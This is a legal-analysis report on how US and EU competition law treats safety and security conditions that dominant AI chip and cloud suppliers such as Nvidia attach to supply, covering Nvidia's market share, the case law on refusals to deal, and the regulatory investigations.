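# Safety conditions set by dominant AI chip and cloud suppliers under monopolization law

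## What supplier safety conditions are, and when a supplier acts alone

A supplier safety condition is a term that makes the supply of chips or cloud computing depend on the buyer's safety or security practices. The chips are the accelerators on which developers train and run AI models. Nvidia, a US company, is their best-known designer. Some developers buy chips, but many rent capacity from a hyperscaler or a "neocloud". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while neoclouds are younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Chips and data-centre capacity are together called compute.

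A compute supplier could influence how developers behave, for example by refusing to sell to a developer that does not test its models for dangerous abilities. The refusal might prevent an accident, but it might also keep out a competitor, which raises questions under competition law (antitrust, in American usage). The main US statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, and its EU counterparts are Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Both systems have one rule for agreements between firms and another for a single powerful firm, and both give a firm far more freedom when it decides alone. The legal treatment of a safety condition therefore depends heavily on whether the supplier is really acting alone.

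### Why compute gives a supplier influence

Chips are physical goods, so a seller can count them and decline to ship the next batch, whereas an algorithm spreads as soon as someone publishes it. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months, and few firms can fill an order of that size.

A cloud provider has more control over its customers than a chip maker does, because it keeps the machines and can cut off a customer at short notice. Once a chip maker delivers its chips, it can rely only on the customer's need for further orders and any data its software still sends back.

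Scarcity strengthens both. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, warns that a company that loses committed capacity for a working AI product may be unable to replace it on comparable terms within a commercially reasonable time. BCLP (2026), another law firm, calls access to large amounts of compute on workable terms "existential" for the leading developers. It also says that hyperscalers gain more strategically from shaping how customers use compute than from supplying it. This is a reason for some caution about safety conditions, because the influence that would let a supplier enforce good practice is also worth money to the supplier.

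This influence is limited because Google designs its own chips, chips already delivered keep running, and a developer that can't accept one supplier's terms will look for another supplier, which may be less careful.

### The kinds of condition

Conditions differ in what they require of the buyer and in how much continuing cooperation the supplier needs to check them, and the second difference matters legally.

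| Condition | What the buyer must do | How the supplier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity check | Disclose who owns it and, if it rents out compute, who its customers are | Documents before the sale, records afterwards |
| Chip location verification | Let the supplier confirm where the chips are | Software on the machines, site visits |
| Published safety framework | Publish its rules for testing and restraining dangerous models | Reading the document |
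| Outside evaluation | Let an independent body test its models | The evaluator's report |
| Incident reporting | Disclose serious failures, thefts or misuse | Mostly by trusting the buyer |
| Use limits | Keep off named uses, such as cyberattacks | Complaints, usage monitoring |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes published safety frameworks as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. The first framework dates from 2023. METR counted twelve developers with one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as smaller developers such as Naver and Cohere, though the number may have changed since.

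AI developers could also adopt most of the safety practices in the table by agreement among themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, incident sharing, common standards and agreed pauses as possible forms of such cooperation, and argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter it. The supplier route is legally attractive because a supplier could demand much the same from each developer separately, without the developers promising one another anything.

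### What suppliers required by December 2026

Nvidia has set the clearest real-world safety conditions, which concern smuggling. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for neoclouds outside the United States. Customers can use this software to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Nvidia added that it would continue to visit customer sites after delivery to check that products remain where the rules permit.

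The software is fairly modest. Converge Digest reports that its agent only reads data and does not alter the host machine, that Nvidia has released the agent's code for inspection, and that it collects figures on the processors, networking, power and heat. Cryptographic proof of a chip's identity works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It is also a voluntary feature that became a condition, since TechInformed, relaying a Reuters report, had described Nvidia's location check as an optional service. It is unclear what happens to a neocloud that declines to install it, because Nvidia has disclosed neither enforcement procedures nor penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

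The law now requires some identity checks. Under an export rule that BIS (2026) announced in mid-November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. It adds that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres run on their own customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier must treat a data centre's refusal or inability to answer as a warning sign. A supplier that asks these questions is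 following the rule, but one that demands more than the rule requires is making its own choice, and antitrust law is mostly about such choices.

Nvidia appears to have gone beyond the rule. Two weeks before the rule came out, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, sales staff gave the instruction orally, it applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that foreign cloud providers were scrambling to respond. Political pressure was part of the background. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, place Nvidia's new compliance measures in the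 run-up to its chief executive's testimony before Congress, where members were trying to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence bill.

None of these terms depends on whether a buyer tests its models, reports incidents or has a safety framework. The nearest public equivalent to a general AI safety condition comes from SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI and in May 2026 leased its Colossus 1 cluster to Anthropic. The cluster was built for xAI's own Grok models, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that it would now serve a direct competitor. Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX would supply AI companies "taking the right steps" for humanity's good and reserved a right to reclaim the compute if their AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, reproduces the posts and remarks that Musk himself would presumably decide what counts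 as harm. The press release contained no such clause, and both Euronews (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported that it was unconfirmed whether the contract did.

The hyperscalers publish acceptable-use policies that forbid things like illegal activity and attacks on networks. These use limits concern what a customer does on the provider's machines more than how carefully it develops a model. Large compute contracts are private, so one could contain a stricter clause without outsiders knowing. But no chip maker is publicly known to sell only to developers with good general safety practice.

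### Agreements and single-firm conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It applies to firms of any size, but only when at least two separate firms have made an agreement. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, above all price-fixing between rivals, as illegal "per se", which means they condemn them without hearing a justification.

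Section 2 forbids a firm to monopolize a market or attempt to, even if it acts alone. A firm acting alone violates it only if it has monopoly power, or is dangerously close to gaining it, and has pursued that power by something other than selling a better or cheaper product. Monopoly power is the power to control prices or exclude competition in a defined market.

An example in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) shows how widely the two sections differ. If an AI lab decides on its own to stop work on a risky model, there is no agreement and section 1 does not apply. If several competing labs promise one another to stop, a court might see an agreement to limit output and condemn it per se. Felstead adds that the commitments and verification that would make the pause credible are also the evidence that an agreement exists.

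The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984). A jury had found that a steel company conspired with its own subsidiary to obstruct a new competitor. The Court reversed, holding that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary are a single enterprise and cannot conspire with each other. It reasoned that agreements between separate firms deserve suspicion because they merge decisions that competition assumes each firm will make for itself. A single firm's aggressive conduct, by contrast, often looks the same whether it is healthy competition or the start of a monopoly, and firms would compete less hard if courts reviewed all of it for reasonableness. So Congress left single firms alone until they threaten to monopolize. The Court accepted that this lets some unreasonable conduct go unpunished.

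A supplier without market power that acts alone can ordinarily turn away customers who fail its safety test without violating either section, even if the test is badly designed or silly.

The reasoning in *Copperweld* fits a dominant supplier of compute less well. If every serious developer needs one company's chips, that company's condition binds the whole industry at once, arguably more tightly than an agreement among developers would, because no developer can quietly defect. Each developer loses an independent decision about how to run its safety work, which is the loss the Supreme Court associated with agreements in *Copperweld*. The statute addresses such a company through section 2, so any challenge to the condition depends heavily on that section and on whether the company has monopoly power.

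### Where acting alone stops in US law

A seller may announce its terms and refuse to sell to anyone who does not meet them. The rule comes from *United States v. Colgate* (1919), which Collins (2014) reprints with commentary in *Unilateral Refusals to Deal*. Colgate, a soap maker, circulated lists of resale prices and cut off dealers who charged less. The government prosecuted it for combining with its dealers. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the charge because, as the trial judge had read the indictment, dealers were not bound to anything and could resell at any price, risking only the loss of future supplies. The Court said that a manufacturer may choose its customers and "may announce in advance the circumstances under which he will refuse to sell".

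The Court added a proviso that the seller must have no purpose to create or maintain a monopoly. The proviso has no practical effect on a small supplier, but it may be the most important part of the sentence for a dominant chip maker, and it brings the analysis back to section 2.

Collins calls the line drawn in *Colgate* a knife-edge and gives an example of how easily a seller can cross it. A seller cuts off a dealer for breaking its policy, and the dealer apologizes and promises to comply. If the seller accepts the promise and resumes supply, the two now have an agreement. The same could happen if a chip maker refused to supply a developer that had no safety framework, then accepted its order on a promise to publish one by spring.

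In *United States v. Parke, Davis* (1960), a drug manufacturer strayed further from acting alone. Parke, Davis wanted to stop retailers in Washington and Virginia from discounting its vitamins. It told its wholesalers that it would drop any of them that supplied a discounter, gave them the names of offending shops, and used one large retailer's willingness to stop advertising discounts to persuade others to do the same. Because this went well beyond announcing a policy and refusing to sell, the Court found a combination. It said that the parties' conduct matters, whatever words they used. It also conceded that a plain *Colgate* policy can have the same economic effect as a forbidden combination, and that the law tolerates this effect only because the seller does no more than refuse to sell.

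The compute market is structured like the one in *Parke, Davis*. Chip makers sell to cloud companies, which rent to developers. A chip maker that declined to sell to developers without a safety framework would be refusing its own customers, but it would be enlisting its wholesalers if it also persuaded cloud companies to refuse those developers and circulated a list of names. The reported 51% rule would enlist wholesalers in this way, because it concerns whom a cloud company may serve. Delivering the rule orally would not prevent it from counting as an agreement if cloud companies assented.

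In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the herbicide maker Monsanto had stopped dealing with Spray-Rite, a discount distributor, after other distributors complained about it. The Court held that complaints followed by a termination do not by themselves prove an agreement, because manufacturers hear from distributors all the time and may act on what they learn. The plaintiff also needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the manufacturer decided independently, and that suggests a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Spray-Rite still won, because there was evidence that Monsanto had told price-cutting distributors they would not receive adequate supplies of a new herbicide unless they kept to its suggested prices, and that one of them gave in and told Monsanto so.

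A chip maker could ration a scarce new product to obtain promises from buyers. Or, if two leading labs warned it that a third was reckless, it could stop selling to the third. Under *Monsanto*, the warning by itself does not prove an agreement. But the chip maker would not be acting alone if it agreed with the two labs to cut off the third, or agreed with another chip maker to apply the same safety terms. Courts would view both agreements with full suspicion, because the first concerns the treatment of a competitor and the second is between competitors.

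Most real conditions will count as agreements because the buyer accepts them as part of a supply contract, and section 1 covers contracts. The buyer can accept without signing anything. Under Nvidia's software licence, a customer agrees to the terms by registering for the software or using it, and the agreement for Nvidia's cloud service has the same wording.

Whether a supplier acts alone or by agreement matters less than it did when *Colgate* was decided. A signed safety term would be a vertical agreement, one between firms at different levels of supply, and courts now judge vertical agreements under the rule of reason, even those that set minimum resale prices. The Supreme Court said in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) that such restraints often pose no danger to competition unless the firm imposing them has market power. A dominant supplier with a signed safety term may therefore face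 claims under both Section 1 and Section 2 of the Sherman Act, but both claims would largely concern its market power, the harm to competition, and its reasons for the term.

### The European line

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms that restrict competition. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) describes it as the counterpart of section 1. Article 101(3) exempts agreements whose benefits outweigh the restriction, if consumers receive a fair share of those benefits. Article 102 prohibits abuse by a dominant firm, meaning one with the economic strength to act largely independently of rivals and customers. Unlike section 2, it has no separate offence of attempting to become dominant. Hua and Belfield stress that conduct can comply with one article and still breach the other. Both articles apply to foreign firms active in the EU, with fines of up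 to 10% of worldwide turnover. The EU courts treat a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one firm, as *Copperweld* does.

The leading case on the line between acting alone and making an agreement concerned a heart drug called Adalat. Spanish and French authorities had fixed its price about 40% below the British price, and wholesalers there bought extra stock to export to Britain. Bayer, the manufacturer, responded by cutting deliveries to roughly what the Spanish and French markets needed. The European Commission fined Bayer in 1996, reasoning that wholesalers who went on buying had tacitly accepted a ban on exports. The EU's lower court annulled the decision in 2000, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2004. The courts held that an agreement needs a "concurrence of wills", which was missing because the wholesalers didn't share Bayer's wish to stop exports and had kept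 trying different ways to get more stock for export.

So a supplier that only limits deliveries is acting alone in the EU as well, even if its customers keep ordering. But in an earlier case, decided in 1985, the Court of Justice held that Ford's decision to stop supplying right-hand-drive cars to its German dealers formed part of its continuing contracts with them, and so fell under the rule on agreements. Compute customers often have multi-year contracts whose details the supplier can adjust over time, and a new safety term introduced under such a contract looks more like Ford's decision than Bayer's.

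A supplier whose conditions fall under Article 101 can sometimes rely on a regulation that exempts most vertical agreements as a class. But the regulation covers only firms with market shares of 30% or less, which excludes nearly every supplier that could be dominant under Article 102.

### Three running examples

Three invented suppliers will serve as test cases for the doctrines that follow.

Example A is a chip maker that accepts large orders only from buyers that have published a safety framework and allow location verification. The law treats these two requirements differently. The chip maker can check for a published framework by reading the buyer's website, so that requirement is close to a pure *Colgate* policy as long as the chip maker seeks no promises. Location verification needs the buyer's cooperation for as long as the chips run, and the chip maker will want that commitment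 in writing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement is a real parallel for location verification, though its purpose is narrower.

Example B is a cloud provider that also develops its own AI models. It requires rival developers to hand over their safety test results before they release a model, and it may suspend them if it objects to the results. This arrangement depends on a contract, so section 1 and Article 101 apply alongside the single-firm rules. The results might reveal what a rival's model can do and when it will launch. If the provider's cloud staff passed them to its own model developers, the transfer would be internal to one firm under *Copperweld*, but that would not apply to a separate lab in which the provider had merely invested. SpaceX's lease to Anthropic is similar in that the supplier has its own models and a claimed power to withdraw, though Musk's posts mention no duty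 to hand over test results.

Example C is a chip maker that requires every buyer to run the chip maker's own monitoring software. The buyer accepts a licence when it installs the software, so the chip maker can hardly claim that it only announced a policy and left buyers to react. If the chips and the software count as separate products, the requirement may also be tying, which means selling one product only to buyers that take another. Nvidia's agent is a real product that resembles this software, but it is free and open to inspection. The chip maker in example C could instead require closed software, charge for it, and turn away a buyer whose existing monitoring tools did the same job.

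## Whether Nvidia and the large cloud providers have enough market power

The single-firm rules apply to the suppliers in the three examples only if those suppliers have monopoly power in the United States or dominance in the European Union. Nvidia is very likely dominant under the European test. It probably also has monopoly power under the US test, although the decision would be harder if a court counted the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each hold too little of the cloud market to meet the US test, and none of them clearly meets the European one.

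### How a plaintiff proves market power

A plaintiff can prove monopoly power directly, by showing that a firm charged far more than a competitive price or kept rivals out. Direct proof is rare, so most plaintiffs instead define a market and show that the firm has a large share of it and that barriers stop other firms from entering or growing.

A market contains the products that buyers treat as reasonable substitutes. Economists often test a proposed market by imagining that one firm controls every product in it and raises prices by about 5%. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many buyers would switch to products outside the market, the market is too narrow, and the economists add the next closest substitute and repeat the test.

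How a court defines the market can decide a case. In *United States v. du Pont* (1956), du Pont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States. The Supreme Court held that cellophane competed with foil, waxed paper and other flexible wrapping, of which du Pont had less than 20%, and the government lost. Economists have criticized this reasoning ever since, because a monopolist raises its price until some buyers start to consider alternatives. Substitutes that are attractive at the current price may therefore be a result of monopoly pricing. Similarly, Google's decision to design its own chips could mean that Nvidia faces a strong substitute, or that Nvidia charges so much that Google saves money by developing a chip from scratch.

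No US statute sets the market share needed for monopoly power. In *United States v. Alcoa* (1945), Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly too little. The Supreme Court inferred monopoly power from an 87% share in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966). Courts now usually accept a lasting share above 70% as evidence of monopoly power, disagree about shares between 50% and 70%, and almost never find monopoly power below 50%. Even attempted monopolization is difficult to prove if the firm has much less than half the market.

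The European threshold is lower. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026) reports that, under the Guidelines the Commission adopted on September 3, 2026, a lasting share of about 50% is normally evidence of dominance in itself, and dominance is generally unlikely below 40%. The law firm calls the 40% line a "soft safe harbor" and warns that the Commission may find dominance at lower shares in digital markets, where switching costs and network effects can protect a leader. EU courts have upheld a finding of dominance against British Airways at 39.7%.

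### Nvidia's share with and without its customers' chips

Nvidia has roughly 90% of the accelerator market according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026), but only about 66% according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Voronoi's figure is for the last quarter of 2025. It includes the chips that Google and Amazon design, and counts all chips by computing power, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Excluding the Google and Amazon chips, Nvidia's share in the same data is about 90%.

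| Chip designers counted | Nvidia's share of computing power shipped |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | 93% |
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei | 89% |
| Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | 68% |
| All five | 66% |

Google accounts for most of the difference, with about 22% of the five-company total. AMD and Amazon have about 5% each.

These numbers are rough. The research group Epoch AI explains in *AI Chip Sales* that most of its ranges span a factor of about two, and that it trusts its Nvidia figures most and its Amazon figures least. Nvidia's share of spending is also probably higher than its share of computing power, because Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is presumably well below what Nvidia would charge for similar hardware.

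A court would have to decide whether chips that a company makes for its own use belong in the market. In *Alcoa*, the trial judge left out the aluminium that Alcoa turned into its own products, but Judge Hand included it because it reduced demand for metal on the open market. By similar reasoning, every chip Google installs in its own data centres is one it does not need to buy from Nvidia, so Nvidia would want the court to count those chips. A plaintiff would answer that a developer whom Nvidia turns away cannot buy the chips Google keeps for itself.

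The plaintiff's answer weakened during 2026. Google now sells systems built on its tensor processing units (TPUs) to other data-centre operators. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that these sales were a "meaningful contributor" to Google's cloud revenue growth in the third quarter. Analysts quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* think Amazon is ahead of Microsoft in selling chips to outsiders. A court might reasonably count the chips that Google and Amazon sell or rent out and exclude those they use only for themselves, which would put Nvidia's share between 66% and 90%.

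Anywhere in that range, Nvidia exceeds the European 50% mark. In the US, a 90% share would give a plaintiff strong evidence of monopoly power. At 66%, the plaintiff would have to rely on decisions such as *Image Technical Services v. Eastman Kodak* (1997), in which the federal appeals court for the western states said that 65% is generally enough for an initial showing of market power. That court covers California, where Nvidia has its headquarters.

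### What protects Nvidia, and which buyers can resist it

A large market share is weak evidence of market power if rivals can expand quickly. The most commonly cited barrier to expansion is CUDA, the software platform Nvidia introduced in 2006 so that programmers could use its graphics processors for general computing. Programmers have spent two decades writing code for it, and moving that code to another company's chips takes time and testing. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court relied on a similar barrier. Most people used Windows, so software firms wrote programs for it, which gave people a reason to keep using it.

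Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips that researchers mention in published papers, found that challengers were still mostly failing to displace Nvidia. Mentions of AMD chips rose from 251 to 472 in a year, but papers mentioned Apple's consumer hardware about twice as often as AMD's. These counts are decent evidence of academics' habits but weaker evidence about the largest AI developers, which rarely publish such details and can afford to rewrite their software. Epoch AI names Anthropic as an outside customer for Google's TPUs. The developers whose models a safety condition would mainly target may therefore depend least on Nvidia's CUDA software.

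Manufacturing capacity may be a harder barrier to overcome. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Most of the latest increase came from multiyear contracts for memory. Rivals cannot buy memory already promised to Nvidia, even if their chips are good.

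Nvidia's prices also suggest market power. Its gross margin was 74.8% in that quarter, so making its products cost only about a quarter of what customers paid. OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* treats high profits over a long period as one sign of dominance. Gross margin leaves out research spending, but Nvidia (2026) still kept 66% of its revenue as operating income after spending $7.1 billion on research in the quarter to July. A defence lawyer would argue that a company with a much better product also earns high profits, and US courts are often receptive to this argument.

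Advisor Perspectives reports quarterly data-centre revenue of $6.7 billion for AMD, the second-largest maker of graphics processors, more than double the figure a year earlier. Nvidia's computing and networking business took in $88.3 billion in the quarter to July. Broadcom competes differently, by helping Google and other large customers design their own chips. Google's share already includes Broadcom's work for Google, so counting that work again would overstate the competition.

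Large customers also limit Nvidia's power. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre products that Nvidia sold in its latest quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A buyer of that size can threaten to design its own chip, and several have done so.

That threat protects only the buyer that makes it, and a neocloud or start-up can't make it. Nvidia's sales to its other data-centre customers, who include neoclouds and ordinary companies, grew 195% in a year, while its sales to hyperscalers grew 71%. The Commission's 2008 guidance, which the new Guidelines replace, gave little weight to buyer power that shields only some customers. In examples A and C, a chip maker in Nvidia's position could therefore have real power over small buyers even if Microsoft could refuse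 its safety terms.

Because the market moves so fast, the OECD suggests that authorities may need to measure market shares by forward orders instead of the most recent years' sales. This could show a larger share for Google if its outside sales keep growing, or for Nvidia if its supply contracts leave rivals short of parts.

### The cloud providers one at a time

Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research figures reported by TelecomTV. Those shares are too low for a US monopolization claim and well under the European 40% line. Other ways of counting don't change this conclusion much. ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) cites an older Gartner estimate of about 37% for Amazon. Excluding private cloud services raises the three companies' combined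 share to 67%, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026), but no single provider comes near half.

Amazon, the cloud market leader, also lost three percentage points of market share in a year while Google gained three, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). SpaceX reached about 3% within a year of starting to sell cloud services.

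A plaintiff might propose a narrower market, such as clusters large enough to train a leading model. The OECD says that three hyperscalers are the main providers of advanced cloud computing for AI, but Computer Weekly reports that neoclouds, with 5% of the whole market, have a substantially larger share of its AI segments. A narrower market could therefore lower Amazon's share. Published data are not enough to establish whether it would, because large training contracts are private and few developers need them.

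Switching costs can also help show market power. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), Kodak argued that it could not have market power over spare parts and repairs because it faced strong competition in selling photocopiers. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that customers who had already bought an expensive machine might accept worse repair terms rather than replace it, especially if they could not have foreseen those terms. Crowell & Moring note that the European Commission also examines whether competition for the original product restrains a firm's conduct in the aftermarket.

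The timing of the condition therefore matters in example B. If the cloud provider tells developers before they sign that they must hand over their safety test results, they can compare that term with what other clouds offer, and a provider with a 26% share has little power to impose it. If the provider adds the term two years into a contract, after a developer has built its systems around that cloud, the developer may have no practical alternative. Lower courts have read *Kodak* narrowly, mostly confining it to customers who could not have known about the restriction when they bought. Sophisticated developers with lawyers will often struggle to show that they could not have known.

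### Treating several cloud providers as one

Article 102 applies to abuse by "one or more undertakings", so separate firms can hold a dominant position together, which EU courts call collective dominance. In *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000), a case about shipping lines that set common rates, the Court of Justice explained that the firms must act on the market as a single entity. Agreements, other economic links or the structure of the market can lead them to do so.

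If the firms have no agreement, the leading test comes from *Airtours v Commission* (2002). The Commission had blocked a merger of British package-holiday companies because it expected the three remaining large firms to restrict capacity together without an explicit agreement. The court annulled the decision. It required proof that each firm could see what the others were doing, that each had reason to fear retaliation if it departed from the common policy, and that smaller rivals and customers could not defeat that policy.

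Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 61% of the cloud market, but they do not fit this test well. Discounts and capacity are set in private contracts, spending is growing 55% a year, and new suppliers are taking business from established ones. The OECD considers the risk of collusion relatively low at the leading edge of AI infrastructure for related reasons, including rapid innovation. A shared safety condition would make one part of their conduct more visible, because each could read the others' published terms, but that alone would not show that they had stopped competing on price or capacity.

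US law has no real equivalent. Courts have generally refused to combine the market shares of independent firms for a section 2 claim. If three cloud providers each adopted the same safety condition without agreeing to, a developer shut out by all three would probably have no US claim, even though the effect on it might be the same as a boycott.

### Financial stakes in AI developers

Nvidia and the cloud providers own stakes in the AI companies they supply, so they may profit if a safety condition holds back one of those companies' competitors.

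Nvidia's equity holdings grew from about $35 billion in January 2026 to $94 billion in July, partly because their value rose. Nvidia has backed OpenAI and Anthropic, though its holdings also include companies that are not AI developers. As of July, it had committed another $25 billion to AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. Nvidia also competes with some of its customers by developing open models such as Nemotron, and it has committed $29 billion to renting cloud capacity for those models and its self-driving software.

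Besides investing in OpenAI, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for data centres that OpenAI will use in Pike County, Ohio. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. The guarantee gives Nvidia a strong interest in OpenAI's survival, and the exclusivity keeps rival chips out of a site planned for more than four gigawatts.

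On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the platform where developers publish and download open models. Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*, expects the purchase to help Nvidia diversify its business. NDTV reports that the price is $12.93 billion and that Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep working with other chip makers, cloud companies and AI providers.

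The cloud providers' links to AI developers are older. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received rights to shares of revenue or equity and varying rights to consultation or control, and that the developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on the cloud companies' services. According to the OECD's summary, staff warned that the partnerships could affect other developers' access to compute and raise the cost of switching clouds, and that they gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get. Staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

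The third warning is close to example B, in which a cloud provider with its own models receives a rival's test results. Google is in that position more fully than most, because it sells Anthropic computing power, owns part of the company, and competes with it by developing Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft also have their own models.

### What authorities have found and what they only suspect

No court has held that Nvidia unlawfully monopolized AI chips, and the OECD found no completed enforcement action that directly concerned AI infrastructure.

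China has come closest to a finding against Nvidia, but the case concerns promises made in a merger. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China's regulator approved the deal on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In 2025 the regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken its commitments. According to Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-K FY2025* (2026), the finding concerns the weaker products that Nvidia sold in China to comply with US export controls. A supplier that limits sales to satisfy one government's security rules can thus break its competition commitments to another.

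The European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox without conditions in 2019. In December 2024 it also cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for dividing work among AI chips. In that review it said Nvidia was likely dominant in graphics processors for data centres. That finding helps a future plaintiff, but it would not bind the Commission or a court in an Article 102 case, and the Commission did not accuse Nvidia of any abuse.

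French investigators raided Nvidia's offices in 2023. In July 2026 the head of France's competition authority indicated that the investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). A formal decision could be the first to rule on Nvidia's conduct in AI chips.

The US Justice Department's investigation began under President Biden and continued under President Trump. Public information about it comes mainly from unnamed sources. NDTV reported in October 2026 that, according to two people, officials had asked whether Nvidia pressured customers and whether it offered larger allocations of AI chips to those that also bought its networking equipment and processors based on Groq's technology. Groq is a start-up that designs chips for running trained models. If Nvidia did reward customers this way, its conduct would resemble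 example C, with hardware in place of monitoring software. Officials have also asked whether the Hugging Face purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. In November, Semafor reported that an antitrust investigation was under way but did not say what it covered, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*.

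In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's designs and hired the start-up's chief executive and other key staff, which raises the separate question of whether it avoided merger review. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) said in *Letter from Senators Warren, Blumenthal to NVIDIA on Groq Deal* that the arrangement appeared designed to evade antitrust scrutiny. According to The Indian Express, the Justice Department has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information and could seek a fine, but would probably not undo the deal. Nvidia defends the deal as the American system working as intended.

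Britain has gone further on cloud computing. In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority found, after a long investigation, that features of the UK cloud market harmed competition, including the cost and difficulty of switching providers. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK customer spending on cloud services and that both had significant market power. The authority was assessing how the market worked and did not rule that either company had abused a dominant position. It recommended a further investigation that could subject both companies to special conduct rules.

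In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on very large platforms. Those duties apply whether or not a gatekeeper is dominant, so the Act could restrict a cloud provider that Article 102 does not cover.

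## Refusing to supply under US law: Aspen Skiing, Trinko and later cases

US law usually lets even a monopolist choose its customers. The main exception covers a monopolist that stops supplying a rival and gives up profit to do so. A chip maker therefore faces little risk of liability for refusing to sell to a developer it doesn't compete with. The risk is greater for a cloud provider that has monopoly power and cuts off a rival AI developer after serving it for years.

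These rules apply to outright refusals. When a supplier offers to sell on restrictive terms, courts instead look mainly at how the terms affect competition. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a report on section 2 that the Department withdrew in May 2009, makes the same distinction. But the two categories overlap, because a supplier that enforces a safety condition eventually has to refuse a customer that doesn't comply.

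### A power company and a ski resort

Otter Tail Power Company sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas, under local franchises that lasted 10 to 20 years. When the franchises expired, a few towns voted to run their own electricity systems. A town system had to buy power wholesale and find someone to carry it there, and Otter Tail owned the only suitable lines. The company refused to sell the new systems wholesale power or to carry power from other suppliers who were willing to sell. Elbow Lake, Minnesota, built its own generating plant, while Hankinson, North Dakota, renewed Otter Tail's franchise.

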